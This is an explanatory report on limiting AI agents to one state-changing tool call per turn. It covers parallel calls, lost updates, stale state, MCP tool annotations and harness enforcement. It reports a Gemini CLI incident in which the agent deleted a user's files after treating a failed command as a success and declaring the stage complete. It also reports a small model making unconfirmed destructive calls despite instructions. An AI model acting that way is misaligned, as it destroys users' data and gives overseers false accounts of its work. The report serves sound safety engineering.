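# Limiting AI agents to one state-changing action per turn

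## How a tool-using agent acts, and what the rule restricts

A tool-using AI agent is a language model with a set of functions that it can ask a program to run. The model only writes text, and the program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. As *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes it, the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested there, returns the results, and repeats until the work is done. Some actions only read information, such as looking up an order, while others change something outside the model, such as sending an email. Under the single-write rule, an agent may request at most one action of the second kind per response, and it must read the result before requesting another such action.

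### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes tool use as a five-step loop. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. The application runs the function, then sends the model a second request with the function's output added to the conversation. The model either answers the user or requests further calls, which the application handles in the same way.

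Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* states that the model returns a function's name, its arguments and an identifier, and that the application is responsible for running the code. Joshi argues that a harness should therefore treat the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness can refuse a call, delay it or ask a person first, so a limit on writes can hold even when the model ignores its instructions.

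Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that if a function throws an error, the developer can send the error message back as the call's result, with a flag that marks it as an error. Joshi is stricter, saying that every call the model issues should get exactly one result, matched to it by its identifier, even if the call never ran. The model has no other view of what happened, so it has to guess or look up anything the results leave out.

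In this report, a turn is one model response, which ends when the model stops to receive tool results or to address the user. Joshi calls roughly this unit a "step" and uses "turn" for everything between a message that starts work and the point when the harness gives control back. Under Joshi's definition, a limit of one write per turn would allow only one write for each message that starts work, which is far stricter than one write per response.

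A read is a tool call that inspects the state of the world without changing it, and a write is one that changes state outside the conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, sorts the tools of a simulated online shop this way. Fetching an order's details is a read, while cancelling a pending order or changing its delivery address is a write. The shop has seven write tools and eight others. Some tools are harder to classify, such as a shell command, which may do either, but the distinction is clear enough to state the rule.

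### From one action at a time to several

Agents used to take one action per response as standard. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model to alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation from the environment, so that each observation could alter the plan. In their question-answering experiments, the model's only actions were searching Wikipedia, looking up a string on a page and submitting an answer. They hand-labelled a sample of runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without acting, and for none when it used ReAct.

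That finding supports looking things up, but it isn't evidence for a limit of one action per response. The experiment never compared single actions with batches, and its question-answering tasks involved no state-changing actions.

Early coding agents inherited the pattern. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for repairing software in which the model produced one thought and one command at each step, then received feedback from that command. When a command printed nothing, the interface reported that it had run successfully, and when an edit introduced a syntax error, the interface discarded the edit and showed the agent the error. The experiments varied the editor, the search tool, the file viewer and the handling of old observations, but always kept the limit of one command per step, so the limit's contribution remains unknown.

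By then, model providers had already relaxed the one-action-per-turn pattern. In November 2023, OpenAI announced that its models could call several functions in a single message. Its example was a request to open a car window and turn off the air conditioning, two state-changing actions that had previously taken several round trips with the model. Google's guide has a similar example, in which the model turns a home into a disco by switching on a mirror ball, starting music and dimming the lights in one turn.

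Models now ordinarily request several tool calls in one response. Claude may do so by default, according to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that a response contains several calls. Both companies also offer a setting that restores the old limit of one call per response. Calls requested in the same turn are usually known as parallel tool calls, a slightly misleading name because the harness may not run them at the same time.

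Running tool calls in parallel made agents faster but introduced a new difficulty. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, criticizes ReAct's sequential traces because they prevent independent operations from running in parallel. It also identifies two core bottlenecks for long chains of calls that include writes: keeping state consistent, and managing race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which operation finishes first. A single-write rule returns to one call per turn, but only for writes.

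### A cancelled order that had already shipped

This example uses the shop from τ-bench and adds two tools, one that places a new order and one that sends email. A customer has ordered a jacket in medium and wants a large instead. The shop's assistant must cancel the order, place a replacement and email the customer a confirmation. As in τ-bench, the shop can cancel an order only while its status is "pending". The assistant checked the status at the start of the conversation, as the benchmark's policy requires, and the order was pending. While the customer was choosing a colour, the warehouse shipped the order. The cancellation will therefore fail, but the assistant can't tell this from the conversation so far.

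| Turn | All three writes in one turn | Each write waits for the last result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests the cancellation, the replacement and an email confirming both. Results: error, order already shipped; replacement placed and card charged; email sent. | Requests the cancellation. Result: error, order already shipped. |
| 2 | Reads one error and two successes. Requests cancellation of the replacement. Result: cancelled. | Explains to the customer that the medium has shipped, and asks whether to order the large now and return the medium on arrival. The customer agrees. |
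| 3 | Requests a second email that corrects the first. Result: sent. | Requests the replacement. Result: placed, with an order number. |
| 4 | Explains the muddle and asks what the customer wants. | Requests an email with the order number and instructions for the return. Result: sent. |

At the end of the first turn in the middle column, the customer has two jackets on order, two charges and a false email that no later action can unsend. The repair in the next two turns takes some luck, because it works only if the replacement is still pending and the model notices that the one error undermines both successful actions.

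In the right-hand column, the model receives the same error before it takes any other action. It can still respond badly, for instance by placing the replacement without asking, but it can take the error into account when it chooses what to do next. The email is also better because it can include the order number, which doesn't exist until the replacement goes through.

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, give a notation that defines the difference between sequential and parallel calls. At step *t* of a sequential trace, the model generates its reasoning and a single call from the user's query and the history up to the observation of step *t* − 1. In a parallel trace, the model generates a set of *m* calls and receives a set of *m* observations. All *m* calls are based on the same history, which ends at step *t* − 1, so none of them can take account of an observation from its own set.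 Their agents did web research, where the calls are searches and page fetches. A search that turns out to be pointless does little harm, whereas a pointless replacement order costs the customer money until someone reverses it.

An earlier version of Anthropic's guide, from June 2026, said that Claude might occasionally batch calls that depend on each other, such as creating a resource and then updating it. It said the developer could dispatch them all, return the natural error from any call whose prerequisite was missing, and let Claude issue that call again. This works when the second call cannot succeed without the first, but not in the jacket example. The shop's software will sell the customer a second jacket whatever happened to the first, so ordering the replacement raises no error. The dependency comes from what the customer wants, which the tools have no record of.

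A problem with one call doesn't necessarily stop the other calls from the same turn. One call can take effect while another is still waiting for a person's approval, which *Stop Means Stop* (2026) ranks among the most severe faults in agent frameworks.

### Four arrangements

Four ways of restricting the assistant are easy to confuse. Let *m* be the number of tool calls in a turn and *w* be how many of those calls are writes.

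| Arrangement | Limit | What the shop assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| One-call rule | *m* ≤ 1 | Every lookup and every write takes a turn of its own. |
| One write, with reads beside it | *w* ≤ 1 | It may request the cancellation together with a stock check for the large jacket. |
| One write, alone in its turn | *w* ≤ 1, and *m* = 1 whenever *w* = 1 | It may batch the stock check with other lookups, but the cancellation goes out by itself. |
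| Several writes, run serially | None on *w*; the harness fixes the order | It may request all three writes at once, and the harness runs the cancellation first. |

The one-call rule is the strictest. An agent that follows it also satisfies the single-write rule, but the one-call rule slows down reads too, even though they don't change state. The policy that τ-bench gives its agents uses the one-call rule, as does the stepwise mode in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), where the model makes one call per turn and reads each result before making the next.

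Allowing reads in the same turn as the write recovers most of the lost speed, but it leaves their timing unclear. If the assistant requests the cancellation and a lookup of that order's status in the same turn, the lookup may run before, during or after the cancellation. Joshi reports that harnesses commonly start read-only calls as soon as their arguments are complete, and hold writes until the model's reply has ended. In such a harness, the lookup would probably return the status from before the cancellation, and the model could mistake it for the outcome. A read about something else, such as the stock of large jackets, doesn't carry this risk.

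If a write must be alone in its turn, any lookup happens either before the write or after its result, so the order is unambiguous. This adds a turn when the lookup could safely have gone out with the write. A rule that allows lookups alongside the write is still a single-write rule. The choice between the two versions depends on how far the designer trusts the model, or the harness, to avoid looking up state that the write is changing.

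Serial execution differs from limiting the agent to one write per turn, although the two can look the same from outside. In serial execution, the harness receives several writes from one turn and runs them one after another. Anthropic's current guide suggests running tools sequentially where they have side effects, shared state or ordering requirements, and describes stopping at the first failure as a valid strategy. Each call that the harness skips still gets a result, marked as an error, with a short explanation that it did not run. For Anthropic's tools that operate a computer or a browser, the harness must run batched calls in order and stop at the first failure.

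Running the calls in order and stopping at the first failure would work well with the shipped jacket. The cancellation fails, the harness skips the replacement and the email, and the model sees the error before choosing again. Serial execution without the stop would not help here, since the replacement would still go through, only slightly later. *Agentao* (2026), a harness for embedding agents in other software, uses serial execution for a narrower purpose. It runs independent tools in parallel and runs calls to the same tool in sequence, to protect output state that those calls share. That rule alone would not put a cancellation ahead of an email.

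Even with the stop, serial execution differs from a single-write rule because the model chose the later writes and their arguments before it saw the first result. The harness can detect a failed call, but it generally cannot detect that a successful call has made the next one wrong. Suppose the jacket had not shipped and the cancellation succeeded, but the result reported that the refund would come as store credit. The customer might well want to spend that credit on the replacement, but the calls already written charge the card for the replacement and send an email promising a refund to the card. Every call succeeds, so the harness does not stop, and the customer gets an outcome they would not have chosen. Under a single-write rule, the model generates a new response between the cancellation and the replacement, so it can ask the customer how to proceed.

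Some systems let a later call use an earlier result without that fresh response. In the program mode of *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a call may refer to the output of an earlier call in the same turn, and the harness fills in the value before running the later call. The confirmation email could then contain the new order number, but the model would still have written the email and decided to send it before the cancellation. A model can also write a short program that makes calls and branches on what they return. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends such programs where the control flow is predictable, and direct calls by default for writes and wherever each result should influence the model's next decision. A program could check that the cancellation had succeeded before placing the replacement order, but it could handle the store credit only if the model had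 anticipated it when writing the code.

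## What the agent learns by waiting for each result

The argument for a single-write rule is that sometimes an unexpected result from one write shows that the next planned write would be a mistake. If the model has not yet requested that next write, it can still change or drop it.

When an agent requests several calls in one turn, it can't use the result of one to decide on another. Waiting for a result helps only if some possible result would change what the agent does next, and that depends on how the writes are connected. For example, an assistant that adds the same label to five unrelated support tickets will rarely learn anything from the first that matters for the second, so the rule adds four turns for almost no benefit.

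### How one call depends on another

Sometimes a call needs a value that only an earlier call can return, such as the order number in the jacket confirmation. A model that requests the order and the email at once has to leave the number out or invent one. Many tools reject an invented identifier, but an email tool will send it to the customer.

A call may instead need a state that an earlier call must create. For example, an agent that wants to make a folder and move files into it chooses the folder's name, so it knows the name before making either call. State dependencies are easier to overlook than missing values because the model can fill in every argument without noticing that the first call must succeed before the second can work.

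Two calls can also change the same resource even when neither requires the other to run first. For example, a refund and a purchase may both change a customer's store credit. Either can go first, but the correct balance after the second depends on what the first did.

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common dependencies between tool calls are. The researchers trained a small model to plan batches of tool calls, and they count one call as dependent on another if it requires an output or a state change that the other produces. Language models judged the pairs among 50,011 tools and found 147,503 dependencies, involving 33,020 of the tools. About 29% of the dependencies were strict requirements, and the rest were orderings that an agent could ignore.

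The 50,011 tools make some 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so two tools picked at random almost never depend on each other. But agents choose calls that serve a common purpose, and those are the most likely to be connected. The shop assistant, for example, requests a cancellation and a replacement together because both serve the same customer. The labels also describe tools, while the rule applies to particular calls. An agent can safely change the addresses of two different orders in one turn, but not the address of one order twice.

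### A conflict test, and a lost update

For shared resources there is a mechanical test. The footprint of a call is the set of resources it reads and writes. Write R(A) for what call A reads and W(A) for what it writes, and likewise for B. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, gives a test for tasks that run side by side, and it carries over to tool calls. A and B conflict if

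W(A) ∩ (R(B) ∪ W(B)) ≠ ∅, or W(B) ∩ (R(A) ∪ W(A)) ≠ ∅.

Two calls conflict if one of them writes something that the other reads or writes. Two calls that only read never conflict. In the slides' example, one task writes a source file that another task reads to write tests, so the tasks conflict even though they write different files.

The test can catch only conflicts that show up in the footprints. Cancelling the medium jacket writes to one order and buying the large one creates another, so the two calls look independent if the footprints cover only the orders. If the footprints also include the customer's card, which one call refunds and the other charges, the calls conflict. Neither footprint records the most important fact, that the customer wants exactly one jacket. UT Austin warns that a "shared evolving invariant" like this can couple two pieces of work even when they touch different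 files. A harness that relies on the test will therefore miss such conditions unless someone writes them down.

When the test finds a conflict, the typical damage is a lost update. Suppose a customer has $50 of store credit. The assistant reads the balance and then has to add a $20 refund and deduct $15 for a purchase, using a tool that sets the balance to a given figure. The final balance should be $50 + $20 − $15 = $55.

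If the assistant requests both changes in one turn and calculates each from the $50 it has read, one call sets the balance to $70 and the other sets it to $35. The later call overwrites the earlier one, so the customer ends up $15 ahead or $20 short, even though both calls report success. Running the calls one at a time doesn't fix this, because the error is in the arguments before either call runs. The assistant could account for the first change and request $70 and then $55, but that works only if the harness keeps the order. Under a single-write rule, the assistant sets the balance to $70, reads the result, and then sets the balance to $55.

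A better tool avoids the problem by offering "add 20" and "subtract 15" and applying each change as one indivisible step, so the balance comes to $55 in either order. However, these changes are less safe to repeat. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes blind writes, which set a value regardless of what was there and can be repeated harmlessly, from read-modify-writes, which build on the existing value. Repeating "add 20" after a timeout would give the customer another $20.

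### A read beside a write comes too late

The same logic applies to lookups. Suppose the assistant requests a stock check for the large jacket and the replacement order in the same turn. The stock check shows that the large is out of stock for six weeks, but the order has already gone in, and the customer has paid for a jacket they need on Saturday.

When the model requests a stock check and an order in the same turn, the check can't inform the order, even if the harness runs the check first. The model wrote the order before it saw any stock figure, and the harness has no instruction to hold the order back. A version of the rule that allows reads alongside the write limits the agent to one write per turn, but the agent makes that write without seeing the results of those reads. The results can only inform the next turn, so to check before acting, the agent has to check in an earlier turn,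 whichever version of the rule it follows.

### An illustrative calculation

The following calculation uses invented numbers, only to show what the value of waiting depends on. A turn contains *n* writes, each of which independently has probability *q* of returning a surprise, meaning a result that should have changed all the later writes.

The first write never comes after a surprise. The second escapes one with probability 1 − *q*, the third with probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of writes with no surprise before them, (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)/*q*. The remaining writes go ahead in ignorance, and their expected number is

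*n* − (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)/*q*.

For five writes and a 10% chance of surprise, this comes to about 0.90. The single-write rule avoids those writes and costs four extra turns. It therefore pays if a misguided write costs more than 4/0.90, or about 4.4 times as much as an extra turn. The break-even point moves a good deal with *q*:

| Chance of surprise per write (*n* = 5) | Expected writes made in ignorance | Break-even cost of a misguided write, in extra turns |
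|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 2.23 | 1.8 |

An extra turn usually takes a few seconds and adds a small sum in model fees. The harm from a wrong payment easily exceeds even the 40-turn threshold, while the harm from a wrong label on a support ticket may not reach the lowest one. The calculation leaves out the turns an agent spends on repairs after a bad batch, so it makes batching look slightly better than it is.

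Independence is the least important assumption. Surprises often share a cause. For example, if the assistant has lost its permission to change orders, all five writes will fail. If each write still has a 10% chance of a surprise, but the surprises arrive all together or not at all, the expected number of ignorant writes falls to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the break-even point rises to 10 turns. If no two surprises ever occur in the same batch, the expected number is 1.0 and the break-even point is 4 turns. Every other pattern falls between these two, so dependence between the results can raise the break-even point to a little over twice its original value but can lower it only slightly. Writes that all fail for lack of permission also do little damage.

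Assuming that every write would do equal harm is a worse assumption. If each write has a 10% chance of an unexpected result and the agent doesn't wait for results, the second write has a 10% chance of following a surprise the agent hasn't seen, and the fifth has a 34% chance. People tend to put the irreversible step last, such as sending a confirmation email, so the most harmful write is often the one most likely to be wrong.

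Suppose that the fifth write is such an email and that a false one does as much harm as 50 extra turns, while each of the other four does as much harm as one extra turn if misguided. Requesting all five at once has an expected loss equivalent to about 17.8 turns. The expected loss is 4 turns under the single-write rule and about 1.6 if the agent batches the first four and holds back only the email. When harms are unequal, waiting is still worthwhile, but waiting only before the dangerous write is much better than waiting before every write.

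The last assumption is that the agent reads its results correctly. If it notices a surprise only with probability *r*, waiting starts to help only at the first surprise it notices, so *rq* replaces *q* in the formula. At *q* = 10%, an agent that misses half of its surprises gets the benefit shown in the 5% row, and the break-even point nearly doubles to 8.4 turns. If it misses nine in ten, it gets the benefit shown in the 1% row.

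### The Gemini CLI file loss

An accident with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, is relevant to this assumption. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, it happened to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, on 21 July 2025. He had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. The agent could not rename a folder from inside it, so it proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

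Jack Vanlightly, an engineer who read the transcript, writes in *Remediation* that the command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded. The agent then moved the files to a folder that didn't exist. Finally, it listed the original folder, found no files there, and declared that stage of the work complete.

How the files disappeared is less clear. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) repeats Gupta's explanation that the Windows move command renames a file when the destination folder doesn't exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before. Commenters on frontpage, a mirror of the discussion forum Hacker News, dispute this. One points out that the agent's command, which used a wildcard to move everything at once, should have stopped with an error if the folder didn't exist. Another suspects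 that the folder did exist and that the agent later looked for it in the wrong place.

For the single-write rule, it matters whether the agent created the folder and moved the files in one turn or in two. The accounts establish this only partly. A commenter on frontpage infers that the first move took only loose files, and that the agent then found the subfolders still in place and moved them separately. If so, the agent received at least one result between the moves and carried on. None of the accounts shows whether it saw the result of creating the folder before it made the first move.

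They also don't show what such a result would have contained. When Gupta asked for his files back, the agent explained that the folder command "likely failed silently". That is weak evidence, since the model was guessing at the cause after the event. The Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* attributes the failure to confabulation, meaning that the model made up a successful operation and based later actions on it. That diagnosis fits best if the agent had received an error message.

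Whether the rule would have helped depends on which of these happened. If the agent requested both commands in one turn and the failure produced an error, the rule could have saved the files. If the agent saw the error and moved the files anyway, it already had the information the rule is meant to provide and didn't act on it. If the command failed without any message, waiting would have produced only an empty result, which the agent could easily have mistaken for success. The incident is therefore poor evidence for the rule, although people could easily cite it as support.

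In all of these cases, it would have helped to follow each write with a check that gives a different result if the write failed. WinBuzzer notes, from Gupta's analysis, that the agent never made a "read-after-write" check, which here means looking for the new folder before moving anything into it. The agent listed the source folder instead, which would be empty whether the files had been moved successfully or lost.

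*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) calls the underlying error "premature belief activation", meaning that an agent adopts a belief such as "order placed" before anything has confirmed the outcome. The paper proposes that the agent adopt the belief only after getting a receipt from the system that carried out the write. This is stricter than a single-write rule, which makes the agent wait for a result but doesn't specify what the result has to prove.

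### Errors that no result reveals

Agents misread results in other ways too. In one user report listed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Gemini CLI overwrote large files with fragments from truncated reads. The agent had the result but mistook part of the file for the whole. It then tried to recover the file with a version-control command, which made the loss worse.

Single reports can't show how often this happens, but a larger study suggests that agents can still easily make mistakes when they work slowly, one step at a time. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, defining a step as one agent turn with one piece of reasoning and one action. The agent failed in 1,184 of the runs. Two people independently reviewed each failed run and marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered,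 and the first visible sign of trouble.

Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and passed the point of no return by about step 12. Half had not shown any outward evidence of a problem until about step 16. Zhao and colleagues trace most failures to epistemic errors, such as misinterpreting evidence, rather than to faults in the environment.

These agents had many chances to learn from results, but for several steps they learned nothing. In the calculation, *q* was low where a surprise would have been most useful. The study doesn't compare batched runs with stepwise ones, so batching might have made matters worse. The models date from 2025, and current ones may read their results better, but even a model that reads well needs a test or a deliberate check to find an error that leaves no trace in the output.

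### When the state changes between the read and the write

Even an agent that waits for every result and reads it perfectly can act on old information. Lyu and colleagues call the difference between the conversation and the world a stale view, and they describe how it arises. When a tool returns a value, the harness adds it to the conversation, where it stays. The model then treats that value as current in every later turn, even if another user or program has changed it since, until a new read or a message corrects it.

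The shipped jacket is an example, and waiting didn't prevent it. The shop's software protected the customer by checking the status again at the moment of cancelling and returning an error because the order had shipped. The rule then gave the assistant time to use that error before ordering the second jacket. If the tool had simply set the status to "cancelled", the assistant would have received a success message about a parcel that was already on a lorry, and would have ordered the second jacket.

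Other agents can cause the same trouble as people and warehouses. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on one live cluster of servers. Agent A had to find every service with a faulty software image and restore the correct image. Agent B had to make a trial copy of one service, using whatever image that service had. A listed the services before the copy existed. B read the faulty image at 4.5 seconds and created its copy at 6.1 seconds, and A repaired the services on its list at 8.2 seconds.

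Both agents reported success, but the copy was left with the faulty image. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right one. A single-write rule for each agent would not have prevented this, because B made only one write, after reading the result of its lookup. The conflict test catches the problem, since A writes the image that B reads, but only if something compares both agents' footprints.

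Approvals and certificates can go stale, just as files and databases can. He and Yu describe a purchasing agent that reads the stock level, looks up a supplier's certificate, applies a spending policy and confirms a manager's approval before it places an order. While the model is still reasoning, another buyer can change the stock, the issuer can revoke the certificate, and the manager can withdraw the approval. The revoked certificate is especially easy to miss because its text stays the same, so a check that the document is unaltered will still pass.

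The single-write rule can make this problem worse. If a turn takes ten seconds, the last of five writes goes out about 40 seconds later than it would in a batch, and anything the agent read before the first write is older by the same amount. The agent should therefore read again before any write that depends on a fact that could have changed, unless the previous result already reported that fact.

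A fresh read shortens the gap between reading the state and changing it, but the state may still change while the model writes its next request. To close the gap, the service has to check the state and change it in one operation. For example, the assistant could ask the service to set the store credit to $55 only if the balance is still $70. If another purchase has gone through in the meantime, the service rejects the request and returns an error, which the assistant can act on before it requests anything else.

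## Which tool calls count as writes

A harness can enforce a single-write rule only if it knows which calls are writes. A small shop could sort its tools by hand in a few minutes. But many agents connect to large collections of third-party tools, some of which read or write depending on their arguments.

Tool names and descriptions are a poor guide to which calls count as writes. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues wrote a program that flagged tools as possibly destructive from their verbs, descriptions, safety labels and confirmation code. When they listed every tool in 40 code repositories, they found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Reading the source code works better but leaves some doubt. Two language models read the code of 366 tools and agreed on whether the tool was destructive for 89% of them.

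### Labelling tools by their effects

In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych avoid the guesswork by building a simulated office and a simulated shop in which every tool declares its effect. There are four effects, and each implies a rule of conduct for the agent:

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its arguments and touches no state | Turning "next Friday" into a date | Skip the call if the value is already known |
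| Read | Looks at state without changing it | Looking up an order | Don't repeat it unless a write has come in between |
| Write | Changes state in a way that someone can correct later | Changing a delivery address | Read the state first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Sending an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The distinction between the last two kinds of call depends on their consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but once recipients have read it, nobody can undo that. The single-write rule doesn't limit pure calls or reads, but it allows only one call per turn from the other two kinds combined.

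Each tool also has a separate flag for idempotence, because a tool's effect doesn't determine whether repeating a call changes the state again. Cancelling an order is destructive, but cancelling it twice leaves the same state as cancelling it once. Adding an item to a cart is easy to correct, but doing it twice puts two items in the cart.

Finally, each tool declares the resources it reads and writes (its footprint) as a pattern that the call's arguments fill in. The tool that updates a calendar event reads and writes the one event whose identifier it receives, while the search tool reads all events. If an argument is still unknown when the harness analyses the call, the harness substitutes a wildcard, so the call conflicts with anything that changes a resource of that kind.

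With these labels, a program can check an agent's behaviour by replaying its calls. Kovalenko and Redchych call a trace (the record of calls in one task) effect-safe if every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed, the agent never repeats a non-idempotent write, and it reads the relevant state before every write.

Before any extra training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, although its instructions told it to confirm irreversible actions. It asked for confirmation before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending something. The model saw the tools' names and descriptions but not their effect labels, so it had to infer that sending is irreversible. Larger models may do better.

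Training on the office tools nearly eliminated these errors there, but in the shop, whose tools the model had never seen, it made 24 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, up from 7 before training. Adding effect labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tool names during training reduced the number to 19, but the improvement in violations per task was not statistically significant. This is a reason to have the harness apply the labels, in addition to showing them to the model.

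An effect-safe trace can still break the single-write rule. If the customer has approved the cancellation, the replacement and the email together, the assistant can look up the order and then request all three writes in one turn. This passes the effect-safety test, but the customer can still end up with two jackets. An agent that deletes one record per turn without asking obeys the single-write rule but fails the test.

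### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Outside a simulation, the label usually comes from whoever published the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, in which a server offers the tools and a client on the harness's side calls them. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of developer documentation, defines them and gives the value that a client should assume when one is missing:

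| Annotation | What "true" means | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool can make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as a web search does | True |

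An unlabelled tool counts as a destructive write that is unsafe to repeat. The read-only annotation determines whether a call counts as a write under the single-write rule. The open-world annotation is irrelevant, since a web search is open-world but changes nothing.

MCP defines "destructive" more narrowly than Kovalenko and Redchych do. It contrasts destructive changes with additions, and sending an email or placing an order adds a record. A publisher could therefore honestly label an email tool non-destructive, and a harness that holds back only the tools marked destructive might let the agent send several emails at once.

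The specification calls all four annotations hints because the client can't verify them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. According to a post on tool annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The compromise was that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A harness that enforces the single-write rule risks little by accepting an untrusted server's label that a tool writes, but accepting a false read-only label would let writes go uncounted.

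Accurate labels can also go out of date. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers maintain a tool's description along with its code. Its annotations need the same maintenance, since a lookup tool may later gain an option that saves something.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a census of how publishers use the annotations. They copied the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a tool list from every remote server in it. The lists they received covered 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers. They didn't call any of the tools, so the census covers what publishers declare, which may differ from what the tools do. It also leaves out servers that run only on the user's own machine.

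About 74% of the tools carried at least one annotation, partly because a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four fields on every one. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotations. A harness that follows the protocol's defaults would treat these as destructive writes, including any that only look up data.

The destructive annotation is even less useful to a harness. Publishers had set it on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on read-only tools, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of all tools were not read-only and were labelled either destructive or non-destructive, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. The true share could be much higher, because many unlabelled tools may be destructive.

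*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), a smaller study, found that 72 of 194 servers had annotations on every tool and the other 122 had none, which suggests that publishers decide once for a whole server whether to label its tools. Someone who wants to apply the single-write rule will therefore often have to label all of a server's tools by hand or count every lookup on it as a write.

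### When the label depends on the arguments

MCP annotations describe a tool as a whole, but the rule applies to each call. A shell is the most common case where the annotation doesn't show whether a call changes state, because a shell runs any command the model writes, whether it lists a folder or erases it.

One approach is an allow list. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a shell tool that runs commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `git branch` without approval, blocks a few dangerous ones, and requires approval for everything else. The harness has to check the entire command, because `cat` prints a file but can overwrite another if its output is redirected, and `git branch` lists branches but creates one if given a name. Joshi proposes that a harness approve only the commands it can interpret exactly, but marks this rule as unresolved, and Joshi's own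 harness did not meet it.

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) argues that a command's text can't prove what it does. Deleting a file that doesn't exist changes nothing, and a Python script can write files without containing any word that suggests a write. The paper's harness makes the model declare each command's action type, then compares the files in the workspace before and after the command runs. If a command declared read-only has changed a file, the declaration was false.

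The comparison is reliable only because the commands run in a sealed environment without network access, where every lasting effect is confined to the workspace. It happens after a command has run, so it can't prevent the first write in a turn. A harness could still use it to prevent a second by running the turn's commands one at a time and stopping as soon as one changes the workspace.

Counting every shell command as a write can greatly overstate how often an agent changes state. In 400 runs on programming tasks, two models made 6,998 calls, of which 3,714 were shell commands. The models declared 96.3% of those commands read-only, mostly because they used the shell to read files and run tests. They made most changes through separate editing tools. By these declarations, about 30% of all calls changed state. If the harness had counted every shell command as a write, the figure would have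 been 81%.

Designers can also reduce the need for a shell. Lyu and colleagues had a program build specific tools with declared footprints for a system that offered only a shell. The program built 25 tools, and the agents then completed 63 of 71 tasks, up from 45.

Saving a draft email is a write that the agent can correct, while sending the email is destructive. If the service has one tool for both, with an argument that decides whether the message is sent, the tool's label has to cover the worst case, so the harness will treat every draft as a sent email. Using two separate tools would solve this, as would having the harness read the argument. According to Model Context Protocol, its working group on annotations is considering whether to evaluate some of them at runtime, which could allow each call to have its own label.

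The Model Context Protocol defines a read-only tool as one that creates no data in any system and has no side effects beyond using computing resources. Taken literally, this excludes any lookup that adds a line to an access log, which would make almost every tool a write. A more practical test is whether a side effect could matter to the user or change what a later call does. A log entry normally does neither, so the lookup can count as a read. A paid credit check costs money, and opening an email may mark it as read and hide it from a colleague who looks only at unread mail, so both are better treated as writes.

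### Several changes inside one call

Labeling a call as a write, even correctly, doesn't show how many changes it makes. Suppose the shop assistant has to cancel fifty orders. If its tool cancels one order at a time, the single-write rule spreads the work over fifty turns. But if the assistant has a shell, it can write a script that cancels all fifty in one call. The rule allows this, even though the model sees no result until every order has been cancelled.

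A batch tool accepts a list of items, so one call can make several writes. Unless the tool itself stops at the first unexpected result, five cancellations in one batch call give the model no more chance to react between them than five separate calls in one turn. A limit on calls counts the batch as one write and the separate calls as five.

Batch tools also differ in how they fail. Some are atomic, meaning they make all of the changes or none, so the agent has only two outcomes to consider. The database tool in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) isn't atomic, and in one simulated fault a batch stops halfway and the agent receives only a timeout. After that single call, the agent doesn't know whether any given row in the batch was changed.

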